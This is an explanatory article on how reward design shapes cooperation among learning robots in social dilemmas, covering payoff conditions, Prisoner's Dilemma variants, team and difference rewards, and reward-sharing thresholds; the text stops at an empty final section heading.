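# Reinforcement learning for robots in social dilemmas: how reward design balances self-interest and collective benefit

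## When do learning robots face a social dilemma?

A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly, yet all are better off if all cooperate. In overfishing, for example, each boat gains by catching more, but eventually few fish are left for anyone. Robots can face the same problem when several share a space and each learns by trial and error to do well at its own task. Engineers write the rule that defines doing well for a robot, which nobody can do for fishermen. Research on how to write that rule draws on game theory and on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward.

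Two delivery robots enter a one-lane corridor from opposite ends, each rewarded only for reaching its own goal. If both drive on, they block each other. If one backs out, both reach their goals, but the one that backed out arrives late. Alghamdi and Park (2025) warn in *Opinion-Driven Decision-Making for Multi-Robot Navigation through Narrow Corridors* that self-centred driving can block such a corridor and end in deadlock. Whether the robots face a social dilemma or only a coordination problem about who goes first depends on the numerical settings in their training program.

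### What a learning robot maximises

The reward is a number that the training program assigns after each step, such as +1 for reaching a goal or −0.3 for a step spent moving. Calling a robot "selfish" means only that its reward counts its own arrivals and not those of other robots. Training produces a policy, the rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does.

Training aims at the return, which adds up all the rewards to come and gives later ones less weight. For robot i it is

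Vᵢ = E[ rᵢ(0) + γ·rᵢ(1) + γ²·rᵢ(2) + … ]

where rᵢ(t) is the robot's reward at step t, E means the average over everything left to chance, and γ (the discount factor) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its face value. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through a lone learner in a corridor of three cells. Each attempted step succeeds with probability 0.8, entering the last cell earns 1, and γ is 0.9. The return comes to 0.98 from the middle cell and 0.86 from the far end.

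With one robot, "best policy" has a clear meaning. With a second, the right model is a Markov game, in which several decision-makers act over time in a shared, changing environment, each with its own reward. According to Garrido-Merchán, this differs from the one-robot case in only two ways. The environment responds to the robots' combined actions, and it returns a separate reward for each robot. As a result, each robot's return depends on the other's policy, and there is no single quantity to maximise.

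The common shortcut is independent learning, in which each robot learns from its own experience and treats the others as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán shows that this is exactly right while the other robots keep their policies fixed. It fails when all of them learn at once, because the environment each robot has just adapted to keeps changing. Independent learners often all end up acting selfishly unless somebody changes the rewards, according to *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026).

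### Four payoffs and four conditions

Now strip an encounter between two robots down to one choice each, to cooperate or to defect. Four payoffs describe it. R ("reward") goes to each robot if both cooperate, and P ("punishment") to each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets T ("temptation") and the cooperator gets S ("sucker"). Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, count the game as a social dilemma when:

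- R > P, so mutual cooperation beats mutual defection;
- R > S, so mutual cooperation beats being exploited;
- 2R > T + S, so two cooperators together earn more than an exploiter and its victim;
- either T > R (greed) or P > S (fear), or both.

*Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas* (Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge, 2024) explains that the third condition makes mutual cooperation the best joint outcome. Without it, two players who meet repeatedly could do as well or better by taking turns exploiting each other. "Greed" and "fear" refer to differences between payoffs and don't imply feelings. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* makes this point explicitly about organisations, and it applies even more to machines.

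Nikkhoo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *PIMbot*, a study of robots in the Gazebo simulator, used this matrix (robot 1's payoff comes first in each cell):

| | Robot 2 cooperates | Robot 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Robot 1 defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

So R = −1, S = −3, T = 0 and P = −2. All the conditions hold, since R is greater than both P and S (−1 > −2 and −1 > −3), and 2R is greater than T + S (−2 > −3). Greed is present because T is greater than R (0 > −1), and fear is present because P is greater than S (−2 > −3). This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation* describes using the same numbers as years in prison.

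Each robot gains one point by defecting, whatever the other does. Yet the collective return, the sum of the two robots' rewards, falls from −2 when both cooperate to −3 when one defects and −4 when both do. In a single encounter, robots that each follow their own reward therefore have no reason to avoid mutual defection, even though it gives the lowest collective return.

Repetition can change that, provided the policies have some memory. Suppose each robot cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. Steady cooperation is worth −1/(1−γ). Defecting now earns 0 and then −2 at every later step, which is worth −2γ/(1−γ). Cooperation is at least as good once γ reaches 1/2, and Garrido-Merchán gives the general threshold for this strategy as (T − R)/(T − P). The monograph therefore warns that an experimenter who finds defection at γ = 0.4 and cooperation at γ = 0.6 may have measured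 only the effect of the chosen γ and learned nothing about the algorithm. Even when cooperation would be stable, learners will not necessarily learn it. In one of the simulated games of Leibo and colleagues, patient learners defected more readily than impatient ones, probably because the benefit of removing a rival came only later.

Two relatives of the Prisoner's Dilemma keep only half of its difficulty. The figures for them below come from Leibo and colleagues.

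| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | −1 | −3 | 0 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Chicken takes its name from two drivers who head straight at each other. Each would rather the other swerved, but a crash is worse than swerving, so there is greed but no fear. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Neither gains by deserting a partner who turns up, so there is no greed, but a hunter who expects to be deserted does better with the hare. Fatima and colleagues report that, for a single encounter, standard theory predicts mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, one defector and one cooperator in Chicken, and either full cooperation or full defection in the Stag Hunt. An engineer would want to know which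 game a pair of robots is in, because in a Stag Hunt it may be enough to get them cooperating once, since neither then gains by defecting. That does not help in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each robot still gains by defecting.

Definitions of a social dilemma differ. Fatima and colleagues recount that the psychologist Robyn Dawes at first reserved the term for games in which defection is best whatever the other player does, which excludes Chicken and the Stag Hunt. They use a looser definition that includes both games and doesn't require 2R to be greater than T + S. Their example of Chicken has payoffs of R = 3, S = 2, T = 4 and P = 1, so 2R equals T + S, and the game would not count as a social dilemma under Leibo and colleagues' definition.

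The conditions also have to hold for each robot on its own scale, because a fleet may mix slow and fast machines, or cheap and costly ones. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) subtract 5 from every payoff of one player in the matrix above. Both players still face a dilemma, but the handicapped player now gets −5 when it exploits its partner, while the exploited partner gets −3. Comparing raw scores would therefore misidentify which player was exploited.

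### Why cooperation is a property of the whole policy

A robot controls its motors many times a second, and none of its actions is inherently "cooperate". The corridor example shows the problem with giving a single action that label. With invented rewards, the robot that gets through first earns 10, and one that stands aside and follows earns 7. Two robots that both stand aside delay each other and earn 5 each, while two that both drive in get stuck and earn 0. If standing aside is cooperation, then R = 5, S = 7, T = 10 and P = 0. These values fail two of the conditions for a social dilemma, because R is smaller than S, and 2R is 10 while T + S is 17.

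The label "cooperate" can also apply to a policy, meaning a way of behaving over many encounters. A polite policy gives way whenever the other robot is nearer to the corridor, which happens in half of all meetings. A pushy policy never gives way. Two polite robots average 8.5 each. A pushy robot that meets polite ones always earns 10. Its polite partner gives way in half of the meetings and earns 7. In the other half, the polite robot drives in expecting the pushy one to wait, has to reverse all the way out, and earns, say, 3, so its average is 5. Two pushy robots earn 0 each. With cooperation defined as the polite policy, R = 8.5, S = 5, T = 10 and P = 0, so every condition for a social dilemma holds and the game is Chicken. The corridor and the rewards are the same as before, and the dilemma comes from applying the label to policies.

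Leibo and colleagues formalized this idea as the sequential social dilemma, which combines a Markov game with two separate sets of policies, one counted as cooperation and the other as defection. Choosing one policy from each set gives two players four possible pairings, and the long-run returns from these pairings are the payoffs R, P, S and T. The Markov game is a sequential social dilemma if the resulting matrix meets the four conditions from at least some starting states.

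Gathering is a simulated grid world in which two players collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other player. A single shot is weak evidence of defection, so researchers measured defection by how often a policy fired. They trained policies under conditions that produced peaceful or aggressive behaviour, had the two kinds play each other, and averaged the scores into a payoff matrix. When the matrix showed a social dilemma, it was usually a Prisoner's Dilemma. This method tests whether a dilemma exists, which is a real advance on assuming that it does.

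The method depends on the experimenter's choices. Cooperation comes in degrees, so the experimenter must choose cut-off points, and policies in between count as neither cooperation nor defection. The definition also requires only that some policies and some states produce the right matrix, so the selection of policies can affect whether a game qualifies. The method is still useful because a payoff matrix alone doesn't show how hard each behaviour is to learn. Leibo and colleagues found Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs in both Gathering and Wolfpack, a game in which two wolves chase a prey. Defection is the harder skill in Gathering because it requires aiming at a rival, while cooperation is harder in Wolfpack because it requires hunting together. Learners may therefore develop opposite habits in the two games even though their payoff matrices look the same.

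*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) defines a social dilemma for larger groups as a situation that meets two conditions. Everyone ends up with less when each individual follows the policy that is best for itself than they would by cooperating, and a single defector could exploit the others' cooperation.

### When only the plan is missing

A deadlock in a corridor does not prove that anyone's interests conflict. Suppose both robots receive a team reward, one number that goes to both. There is then no temptation and no sucker, since whatever one robot earns the other earns too. They can still fail. Garrido-Merchán gives an example in which each robot has three options and both receive the same payoff:

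| | Robot 2: A | Robot 2: B | Robot 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1: A | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| Robot 1: B | −20 | 6 | 0 |
| Robot 1: C | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The best plan, obvious to anyone who can see the table, is for both robots to choose A. But early in training, each robot faces a partner that is still choosing at random. Against such a partner, A earns −3.33 on average, B earns −4.67 and C earns 1.33. Each robot therefore learns to choose C, the safe option, and the pair gets 4 when it could have had 10. This is a pure coordination problem, because the same outcome is best for both robots and they lack only a shared plan.

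*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) treats miscoordination and conflict as separate failure modes, but in practice they tend to occur together. *GameChat* (2025), on robots that settle the right of way by talking, illustrates a deadlock in which the robots do not know which should go first. In *Social Behavior as a Key to Learning-based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Dilemmas*, He, Duhan and colleagues (2024) describe selfish robots stuck in a narrow passage. They call this a social dilemma, but they trace it both to clashing individual interests and to the fact that all the robots run copies of the same neural network, so two robots facing each other in mirror-image positions tend to make mirror-image moves.

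No change of reward would remove that second cause. If two identical robots follow the same deterministic rule and see the same thing, they will both advance or both retreat, even if the rule is meant to benefit the group. A useful check is to imagine that each robot receives the sum of everyone's rewards. The social dilemma is the part of the problem that this change would remove. Anything left is a coordination problem, which calls for a convention, a signal or some randomness.

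### Where the self-interest comes from

Robots acquire conflicting rewards in two quite different ways, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

Learning robots may face a social dilemma when they have different owners. Delivery companies that share streets or airspace may decline to coordinate their routes because their economic incentives differ, as *Learning Ordinal Response Policies in Rank-Based Stochastic Prize-Collecting Games* (2025) argues for self-interested fleets. Standard methods for planning the paths of many robots omit this case because they assume full cooperation, a gap that *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (2026) sets out to fill. In *Scalable Mechanism Design for Multi-Agent Path Finding*, Friedrich, Zhang and colleagues (2024) observe that most such research assumes that the system knows what each robot's delays cost, or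 even sets those costs itself. An independent drone operator could exaggerate the cost of a delay to get priority. *Fairness Driven Multi-Agent Path Finding Problem* (2026) starts from the same concern about private costs.

"Self-interested" has a much milder meaning in *FACA* (2025), a collision-avoidance method, where each robot minimises its own travel time but still shares information honestly. Honest sharing is a reasonable assumption within one company, but it would need some justification between competitors.

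The dilemma can also come from the designer. One owner runs the whole fleet, but the training program scores each robot on its own trips, which is simple and easy to extend to more robots. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), Wolpert and Tumer asked which reward functions for individual learners will produce a good result for the whole system when the learners pursue them successfully.

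*Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) uses a road example from earlier work that shows a dilemma with six parties. Six vehicles travel between two towns by two routes. Each route has a narrow stretch, where each vehicle's cost is 10 times the number of vehicles on it, and a long stretch, where the cost is 50 plus that number. The two routes have these stretches in opposite order. With three vehicles on each route, each vehicle's total cost is 30 + 53 = 83. A new short cut then links the two narrow stretches, with a cost of 10 plus the number of vehicles on it. By these formulas, the first vehicle to use the short cut lowers its own cost to 81 and raises that of three others to 93. More vehicles follow, and once none can gain by switching, all six have a cost of 92, which is higher than before the short cut opened.

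If the six vehicles belong to six firms, resolving the conflict requires a toll, a treaty or a regulator. If they belong to one firm, the conflict exists only because the firm scored each vehicle on its own travel cost, and the firm can remove it by scoring each vehicle on the total instead. The first vehicle to take the short cut would then lower its own score, because it would raise the total from 498 to 524.

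Designers often use this freedom to mix individual and shared rewards. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), a robot earns 0.5 when it first reaches its own goal, and every robot earns another 1 when all of them are at their goals at the same time.

Even when their interests don't conflict, robots may not learn to behave well. In *PRIMAL*, Sartoretti, Kerr and colleagues (2018) trained path-finding robots, mostly in simulation, with a final demonstration that mixed real and simulated machines in a mock factory. Without special measures, the robots raced to their goals and stayed there, even when they were blocking others. Sartoretti and colleagues call this selfish, but in their reward table each move carries a penalty of 0.3, and every robot receives 20 once all are at their goals. A robot that uses four moves to let another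 one past therefore loses 1.2 and stands to gain far more. This looks less like a Prisoner's Dilemma than a Stag Hunt, or simply a failure to learn that a small loss now leads to a large reward later. The researchers briefly tried joint rewards among robots within sight of one another, but saw no noticeable difference and dropped the idea. They succeeded by combining a penalty of 2 for blocking with demonstrations from an expert planner and more cluttered training maps. When they left out any of the three, training either failed or produced a worse policy.

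## What goes wrong with purely individual rewards and with purely shared ones?

The two simplest ways to reward a group of robots are to score each robot on its own task and to give every robot the group's total score. Individual rewards can teach robots to take from one another or to leave shared work undone. A team reward removes that conflict but makes it very hard to tell what each robot's actions contributed. Almost all the evidence on both problems comes from simulation, except for one experiment with four and eight small robots on a tabletop.

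### Four games for selfish learners

Researchers have studied individual rewards mostly in simulated games, where players move around a grid and each learns from its own score. They often use the same four games.

| Game | What earns reward | Where the dilemma lies |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Each apple is worth 1, and a new one appears after a fixed delay | Hitting a rival twice with a beam removes it for a while and leaves all the apples to the attacker |
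| Wolfpack | When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf close enough gets a reward, which is larger if both are there | A wolf can hunt alone for less, without the trouble of coordinating |
| Harvest | Apples, which regrow faster when more apples are left nearby | The picker gets the apple, while everyone suffers from the slower regrowth |
| Cleanup | Apples, which grow only if players keep a nearby river clean | Cleaning earns nothing, and everyone can eat the apples that result |

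Leibo and colleagues introduced the first two. In Gathering, they varied how soon apples returned and how long a hit player stayed out of the game. Players learned to fire more often when apples were scarcer or a hit removed the rival for longer. The reward was always 1 for an apple and nothing for a hit. When apples returned faster than one player could collect them, even patient players did not learn to attack, since removing a rival brought no extra apples. A fleet operator might likewise reduce some conflicts by adding chargers or loading bays, without changing the reward.

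In Wolfpack, the researchers varied the bonus for a joint capture and the distance within which a second wolf counted as present. Raising either led to more joint captures. Some wolves cooperated by meeting first and then hunting together, while others found the prey and waited beside it for a partner.

Changing the learners also affected how often they defected. Larger neural networks led to more defection in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. In each game, the larger networks did more of whatever was harder to learn. Greater capability therefore does not consistently increase or decrease cooperation. Learning from a larger store of past experience reduced defection in both games, probably because players became better at dodging the beam in Gathering and at hunting together in Wolfpack.

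### Emptying a shared resource

Harvest adds a resource that the players can destroy. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) describes a version in which a picked apple's chance of regrowing in each step depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it. The chance is 0.1 with more than four apples, 0.05 with three or four, 0.01 with one or two, and 0 with none. A picked apple therefore takes an average of 10 steps to regrow in a well-stocked patch and 100 in a nearly bare one. A stripped patch stays bare until the game resets at step 1,000.

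A player alone on a small map learned to harvest apples without exhausting them. The learning algorithm could therefore learn to hold back when the player that did so also got the benefit. With many players, training went through three phases.

For about the first 900 episodes, players wandered and picked whatever they came across, and apples stayed plentiful. Then each player learned to pick as fast as it could, and the apples ran out about halfway through an episode. Although each player had become more skilled, at the worst point the group collected less than half as many apples per episode as it had at the very start, when players moved at random.

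From about episode 1,500 the harvest recovered, eventually to slightly above its original level, because the players began firing a beam at each other when apples were scarce. The beam removed a player for 25 steps, and with fewer players active, the apples had time to regrow. The players had not learned restraint, and they harvested much less sustainably when the researchers disabled the beam.

In another experiment, only one of twelve players could fire the beam. It learned to drive the others out of one part of the map and harvested sustainably there, while the others stripped most of the rest of the map. The researchers then gave every player the beam and put walls around the apple patches. Where a patch had a single entrance, the first player to learn to guard it could take most of the reward for a long time, and on one map with a richer corner, the others never caught up.

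Perolat and colleagues therefore tracked equality, sustainability and peace (how much of the time players were not out of the game) alongside the total harvest. An engineer who looked only at the total would have judged the late phase of training a success. But the players still faced a social dilemma in that phase, because a policy that used the beam earned more than one that did not, whatever the others did, yet the average return was highest when seven of the players did not use it.

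Individual rewards fail more completely in Cleanup. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) report a mean return of 0 there in *SocialJax*, a set of fast versions of these games. In their version of Cleanup, apples grow only if at least three players clean, so a player that starts cleaning alone gets no apples from it, and trial and error gives it no reason to continue. This is partly a coordination problem, but solving it doesn't remove the dilemma, because once enough others are cleaning, a player does better by only eating. Cleanup is therefore a natural test for rewards based on fairness.

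### When self-interested learners do cooperate

Selfish learning doesn't always end this badly. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, worked out mathematically when cooperation is stable among learners that each pursue only their own reward. Their basic model is the donation game, in which a player that cooperates loses c and gives the other player a larger benefit b, while a player that defects does neither. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0.

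Even without repeated encounters, learners that explore too little can appear to have solved the dilemma. With b = 2 and c = 1, learners that start with optimistic enough estimates can settle into frequent cooperation, but only if they explore less than about 29% of the time. They keep cooperating because they have not tried defection often enough to learn that it gives a higher reward.

Real cooperation needs some link between defecting now and losing later. Suppose the same two players meet repeatedly and both use a rule called win-stay, lose-shift. Each cooperates after a round in which both made the same choice, and defects after a round in which their choices differed. A player that defects once saves c. In the next round both defect, which costs it b − c, and then both return to cooperation. With discount factor γ, cooperating is better if

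γ(b − c) > c, or equivalently γ > c/(b − c).

Permanent defection after a single offence is a harsher threat and needs only γ > c/b to sustain cooperation. But one exploratory mistake then ends cooperation for good. In the simulations, the learners settled on the more forgiving rule.

Geng and colleagues derived similar conditions for other links between present and future. The last column uses the values from their simulations, where c = 1.

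| What a defector later loses | Condition for stable cooperation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The partner's cooperation | γ > c/(b − c) | γ > 0.25, with b = 5 |
| Its good reputation, which others see with probability q | γq > c/b | γ > 0.22, with b = 5 and q = 0.9 |
| A productive environment, where the benefit falls from b₁ to b₂ | γ > c/(b₁ − b₂) | γ > 0.33, with b₁ = 5 and b₂ = 2 |
| The same, in a group of k players | k < r₁ + γ(r₁ − r₂) | At most 4 players, with γ = 0.999 |

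In the group version, the game multiplies each contribution by r and divides the result equally among the k players. The multiplier r is 2.8 while the environment is productive and 1.2 after it degrades. Cooperation is harder to sustain in larger groups because each player has less influence over what happens next.

Leibo and colleagues found that patient players defected more, but in Gathering the benefit of an attack comes later, while in the donation game defection brings an immediate gain and a later loss. The Gathering players also chose each move from the current image alone, so they could not remember an attack and retaliate later. Harvest adds another obstacle to cooperation, because a patient player that leaves an apple to help the patch recover gains little if another player picks it.

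Learners may also fail to reach cooperation even when it would be stable. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026), 32 simulated learners repeatedly played the Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours in a network. The benefit was five times the cost and γ was 0.99, far above the thresholds in the table. Yet most runs ended in complete mutual defection in random networks where any two learners had more than a 20% chance of being linked. Sparser networks produced more cooperation. Learners in this experiment saw only their opponent's last move. In the reputation model of Geng and colleagues, a learner also sees its own standing, which probably makes it easier to connect a past defection with bad treatment now.

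Long time horizons help robots but are not enough. The robots also need to meet the same partners again, carry a reputation, or be affected by the damage they do to their surroundings. Robots that pass each other only once in a corridor may meet none of these conditions.

### What a team reward hides

Switching from individual rewards to a team reward can greatly raise the collective return. Guo and colleagues found that it raised the mean return from 67 to 420 in the open version of Harvest and from 0 to 970 in Cleanup.

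Shared rewards make learning harder. As Moghaddasi (2026) explains in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, every team member receives the same reward whether its own action was useful, redundant or ineffective. Working out who contributed what is called the credit assignment problem.

With a shared reward, robots have more trouble detecting the effects of their own actions as the team grows. Suppose 100 robots collect items independently, and luck typically moves each robot's haul up or down by 2. The total then typically moves by about 20, because independent fluctuations grow with the square root of the number of robots (2 × √100). A robot that finds a way to collect one more item per run has to detect that improvement against swings of 20, compared with swings of 2 under an individual reward.

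In *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) named a related failure the "lazy agent" problem, which they met when training teams on a single joint reward. *Learning to Coordinate via Multiple Graph Neural Networks* (2021) describes the typical case, in which one agent is active and the other idle. This can happen when one robot learns a useful skill while the other is still moving more or less at random. The second robot gets in the way, so the team reward falls whenever it moves. It therefore learns to stay still while the first robot's work keeps earning the team reward.

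The lazy robot would receive more reward if it learned to help, because the team would collect more. Its behavior resembles free riding, but a free rider gains by enjoying a shared benefit while leaving the work to others. The lazy robot does nothing because its learning has stalled, so it needs better information about the effect of its own actions rather than threats or extra incentives.

As a remedy, Sunehag and colleagues trained a network that splits the team's expected return into one part for each agent, with the parts adding up to the whole. Guo and colleagues found that this method beat individual rewards in several of their games but did poorly in the harder dilemmas. They attribute the poor results to the method's simple addition of the parts. Keeping some individual reward can also help. In Cleanup, a mixed reward that weighted each other player's reward half as much as the player's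 own reached 1,780, nearly double the result of the pure team reward, although the runs varied widely.

Separate owners have a more basic reason to object to a team reward. Suppose a robot can give up 3 of its own deliveries so that a competitor's robot can make 5 more. The team reward rises by 2, so the robot learns to do this, and its owner loses 3 deliveries. Each owner would also need figures it could trust on what every other robot had earned. An owner might also gain by secretly switching its own robot back to an individual reward. In Cleanup, for example, a policy trained that way does better than the cleaners if enough others keep cleaning. A team reward therefore suits a fleet with one owner, or owners with an enforceable agreement to share the proceeds.

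### Paying each robot for the difference it makes

A reward can keep the group's aim and still tell robots apart. The difference reward compares the group's result with what it would have been without the robot in question:

Dᵢ = G(all) − G(all without robot i)

Here G is the group's result, such as the number of items collected. Wolpert and Tumer proposed this in 1999 under the name "wonderful life utility".

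Say three robots collect 12 items, and robot 3 brings in 3 of them. Without robot 3, the other two would have collected 13.

| | Robots 1 and 2 | Robot 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| With robot 3 | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Without robot 3 | 13 | – | 13 |

Robot 3's individual reward is 3, which makes it look useful. Its team reward is 12, which doesn't measure its own contribution. Its difference reward is 12 − 13 = −1. It adds 3 items, but the others deliver 4 fewer because of it, perhaps because it crowds the place where they unload.

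Now suppose robot 3 learns to wait outside until the others have unloaded. It brings in only 2 items, but the others bring in 12, for a total of 14. Its individual reward falls from 3 to 2, so a selfish learner would go back to pushing in, but its difference reward rises from −1 to 14 − 13 = 1.

The difference reward and the group's total both rise by 2. They match because the second term in the formula describes a world without robot 3, so nothing robot 3 does can change it. As long as the other robots keep their behaviour fixed, any change that raises robot 3's difference reward must raise G by the same amount. The subtraction also removes much of the variation caused by the other robots, which is why the difference reward helps with credit assignment.

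The difference reward has limits. If a box needs three robots to lift it and only two are pushing, removing either one changes nothing, so both get a difference reward of 0 however close they are to succeeding. Someone also has to define what "without the robot" means. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) describes the usual solution, replacing the robot's action with a default one, and notes that choosing the default can be problematic. If the robots have separate owners, an owner whose robot made three deliveries would also not be satisfied to see it receive −1.

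The main difficulty is that the second term describes something that never happened. A simulator can go back and run it. Moghaddasi built a simulated wildfire for this purpose, in which eight units (four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft) fight a fire on a 64-by-64 grid. To calculate a unit's difference reward, the program replays one step without that unit's firefighting and compares how much burns. Both versions use the same random numbers, so the unit isn't credited for chance differences in how the fire spreads. Under an earlier version of the rules, using separate random numbers made the variance of the reward 934 times as large.

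Moghaddasi used the same learning algorithm to train teams with different rewards, eight times per reward, and tested them on 30 new fires. The score measures how long cells burned, so lower is better.

| Reward for each unit | Burn score |
|---|---|
| Team reward | 26.6% |
| Local reward for treating cells at or next to the fire | 24.7% |
| Difference reward | 20.9% |

The difference reward outperformed the local reward and the team reward in all eight matched comparisons with each. The local reward, a kind of individual reward, outperformed the team reward even though the units had no conflicting interests. But it rewards two units for treating the same cell, and it rewards work that saves nothing.

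Learning the missing term from experience worked much less well. Moghaddasi also trained a neural network to predict the team's return and used its predictions to assign credit to each unit. This scored 27.0%, no better than the team reward. Although the four networks he examined predicted returns well, the credit they gave to individual actions was 9 to 42 times too large.

### A difference reward that robots can measure themselves

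Physical robots can't replay events to see what would have happened if one of them had acted differently. In *Heterogeneous foraging swarms can be better*, Kaminka and Douchan (2025) approximated a difference reward using only each robot's own clock and its view of nearby robots. Their robots forage, searching for items and carrying them home. They don't communicate with one another, and they learn how to react when they are about to collide.

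After each such encounter, a robot spends some time avoiding the collision (A) and then some time on its task before the next encounter (P). In earlier work, Kaminka and colleagues had robots minimise the share of time lost to avoiding collisions, A/(A + P), which they call the effectiveness index. This individual reward can lead robots to act against the group's interest. For example, when some robots are trying to enter the home area with items while others are trying to leave, those outside should back off. But backing off increases their own lost time, so they learn to push forward and block the exit.

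Kaminka and Douchan first proved that, under simplifying assumptions, the swarm's total result falls in a straight line as the share of time it spends avoiding collisions rises. They then derived a difference reward from the sum of all the robots' indices. In practice it comes down to adding the delay that a robot causes to others:

(A + estimated delay to other robots) / (A + P)

Suppose a robot that pushes forward loses 2 seconds and then works for 18, for an index of 0.1, while one that backs off loses 6 seconds and then works for 14, for an index of 0.3. Pushing is better by the original index. But if pushing delays two neighbours by 5 seconds each, its corrected index is (2 + 10)/20 = 0.6, while backing off delays nobody and stays at 0.3.

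The robot cannot observe how long the others were delayed, so it estimates the total by multiplying the number of nearby robots by a typical delay from its own experience, such as the average time lost with its quickest avoidance method. The proof that individual improvements help the swarm applies to the exact reward, not to these estimates.

The study also supports giving robots different roles, so that they don't all react to a collision in the same way. Kaminka and Douchan tested this in a warehouse simulator with 20 robots, which could make either a short evasive move (20 milliseconds) or a long one (2 seconds). They fixed the proportion of robots using each move in advance, with no learning. The swarm did best when roughly 30% to 50% of the robots used the short move, and worst when all used the same one.

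Learning robots formed mixed swarms without anyone assigning roles. Whether the corrected reward helped depended on the learning algorithm. The original index gave the best result with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, but one version of the corrected index did best with a variant that gives more weight to longer intervals between collisions.

The physical test used Krembots, cylindrical robots 6.5 centimetres across, on a table of 150 by 80 centimetres with 11 places to pick up items. Picking up was simulated, but the driving and collisions were real. Each run lasted an hour, and the researchers counted the items from the last 15 minutes. With four robots, the best swarm was one in which every robot used a short evasive move of half a second. With eight robots, mixed swarms did best. In one comparison, the robots reached such a mix by learning from the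 uncorrected index, and about half of them came to prefer the short move. The results are therefore better evidence that varied behaviour helps a crowded swarm than that the corrected reward does.

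## How much of the others' reward must each robot count?

A robot's reward can fall between an individual reward and a team reward, counting the robot's own result most but also giving some weight to the results of others. Such a mixture still partly reflects what the robot's own actions achieved, and it can remove the incentive to defect. Researchers can use game theory to calculate exactly how much weight the others' results need in small games, and they have estimated it by experiment in larger ones. All of those experiments used simulated games, not physical robots.

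### Two ways to write the weight

The simpler formula gives a robot's own reward a share s and the other robot's reward the rest:

s·own + (1 − s)·other

Setting s = 1 gives each robot its individual reward. Setting s = 1/2 gives it half the team reward, which favours the same behaviour as the full team reward.

The other formula comes from social psychology, where social value orientation (SVO) describes how a person divides resources between self and others. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, write it with an angle φ:

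cos φ·own + sin φ·other

A robot with an angle of 0° is selfish, one at 45° weighs both rewards equally, and one at 90° is altruistic. A negative angle makes a robot competitive, so it gains when the other loses. From 0° to 90°, the two formulas are interchangeable when tan φ = (1 − s)/s, because only the ratio of the weights affects which policy is best.

In a group, "other" usually means the average of the other robots' rewards, so the same angle gives each of them less weight as the group grows. In a group of five, a robot at 45° counts its own reward four times as much as any one other robot's. To count all n robots equally, it needs s = 1/n, or tan φ = n − 1, which puts φ at about 76° for five robots.

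### The threshold for two robots

In the Prisoner's Dilemma matrix from the first section (R = −1, S = −3, T = 0, P = −2), a robot always gains 1 by defecting. It also always costs its partner 2, because the partner falls from −1 to −3 if it cooperates and from 0 to −2 if it defects. Switching from cooperating to defecting therefore changes the weighted reward by

s·1 − (1 − s)·2 = 3s − 2

Defecting brings no gain if this quantity is zero or less, so cooperation is a best reply to either move exactly when s is at most 2/3, meaning each robot passes on at least a third of its reward. In terms of the angle, the condition is cos φ ≤ 2 sin φ, or tan φ ≥ 1/2. The smallest sufficient angle is therefore about 26.6°, well below the 45° that gives both robots' rewards equal weight.

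With s = 2/3 the matrix becomes:

| | Robot 2 cooperates | Robot 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 cooperates | −1, −1 | −2, −1 |
| Robot 1 defects | −1, −2 | −2, −2 |

Each robot's reward now depends only on what its partner does. An engineer would choose s slightly below 2/3, so that cooperating is strictly better.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) call this limit the self-interest level. It is the largest share of its own reward that each party can keep while cooperation remains its best choice. Adding a constant to every payoff, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the level. The versions of Chicken and the Stag Hunt in the first section also have a level of 2/3. Sharing rewards removes greed in Chicken and fear in the Stag Hunt.

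Roesch, Leonardos and Du (2024), in *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas*, use a related but less strict measure. They add α times the group's total reward to each player's own reward, then find the smallest α at which the best joint outcome is stable, meaning that no player gains by changing its action alone. For the Prisoner's Dilemma above, α is 1, so a robot's own reward counts twice as much as its partner's, the same 2:1 ratio as before. For the Stag Hunt, α is 0 because that game involves no greed. Willis and colleagues also require cooperation to be the best reply to a partner that defects. Their standard suits robots that are still learning, because a partner may do anything early in training.

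### Who should share with whom

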